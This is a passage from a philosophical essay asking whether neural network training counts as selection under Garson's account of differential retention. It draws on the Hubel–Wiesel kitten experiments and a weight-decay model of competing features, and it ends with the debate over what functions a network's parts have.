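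Guess-and-check is much more like natural selection, since it discards random networks that don't fit the training data. But in an exact tie it never discards a network for using shape rather than colour, so this selection doesn't break the tie. If most of the surviving networks use colour, that is because colour was already more common among the networks in the original pool that fit the data.

There may still be selection among competing features inside a single network. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, makes a similar proposal about synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Synapses don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Garson counts this *differential retention* as a form of selection, provided that the synapses belong to one population and affect each other's chances of lasting. If a synapse merely gets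 stronger with use, he calls that *construction* rather than selection.

The evidence for competition between synapses comes partly from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months, nearly all the cells came to respond only to the open eye. The covered eye lost its connections because the other eye was active. Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss, since kittens raised in the dark kept about as many cells that responded to both eyes as normal kittens did.

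Shah and colleagues' results show the same pattern, since the presence of a rival feature kept networks from using the slabs. One hypothesis is that synapses in the cortex compete for a growth-supporting substance from the target cell. When experimenters supplied more of it, the usual division of the cortex between the two eyes did not develop. The corresponding limited resource in a network would be the remaining error. Pezeshki and colleagues kept the error from running out by penalizing large outputs, and the neglected feature then had more influence on the network's answers.

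Garson's standard, however, requires that the losing feature *last* less well, not only that the features compete over growth. Take the features of strength 3 and 1 again, each passing through two weights in a row. Let both weights have the value $u_1$ for the stronger feature and $u_2$ for the weaker one, and let $g = 1/(1+e^m)$ be the remaining error at margin $m$. With very small steps, $u_2$ grows at the rate $g\,u_2$. This rate becomes very small as $g$ falls but is never negative, so training constructs the two features at unequal speeds and never shrinks the weaker one's weights.

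Weight decay changes the result. If it shrinks every weight at a rate $\rho$, then

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = (3g-\rho)\,u_1, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = (g-\rho)\,u_2 .$$

The stronger feature stops growing when $3g = \rho$. With $\rho = 0.03$, this happens when the remaining error has fallen to 0.01, at a margin of about 4.6. The weaker feature's weights shrink whenever the error is below 0.03, so they now halve about every 35 units of time and eventually all but disappear. If the stronger feature is absent, the weaker one grows until the error falls to 0.03, at a margin of about 3.5, and then persists. If the two features are equally strong, their weights grow and shrink at the same rates, so neither displaces the other.

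This is differential retention through a shared resource, and it fits the definition that Garson adopted in a later paper. Critics had objected that differential retention is too common to count as selection. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting the waves. Garson first replied that the rocks don't affect one another. The critics then described rocks that do, such as rocks grinding together in a tumbler. Garson's revised account requires the members of a population to affect one another's ability to use a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but share no resource in this sense, whereas features in a network with weight decay share the error, since each feature that reduces it leaves less for the others to reduce.

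Training doesn't fit Garson's definition perfectly, because the definition is about separate individuals of the same type, and a network may use the same hidden units for both colour and shape. But training is closer to natural selection than Sober's toy is in one respect. Fodor noted that competition is central to Darwinian selection but absent from the toy, which would sort a single ball the same way. In training, removing one feature changes what happens to the other.

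Selection of this kind would give functions to a network's parts. For Garson, a part's function is whatever activity caused it to be retained. A unit that responds to red would have been retained because responding to red reduced the training error. When the network later puts a blue triangle in class 2, that unit is still doing what it was retained for, so nothing has malfunctioned.

Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, thinks that only things that reproduce can acquire functions in this direct way, and that other things get a *derived* function from whatever made them. A chameleon's skin, for example, may produce a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern is still for concealment because the pigment mechanism is. If we apply this idea to training, the colour unit gets its function from the purpose for which engineers built and ran the program. If they wanted a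 triangle detector, a network that puts a blue triangle in class 2 is malfunctioning. Garson's account disagrees about the blue triangle because it judges the unit by what it did in training, but neither account requires the training process to have a target of its own.
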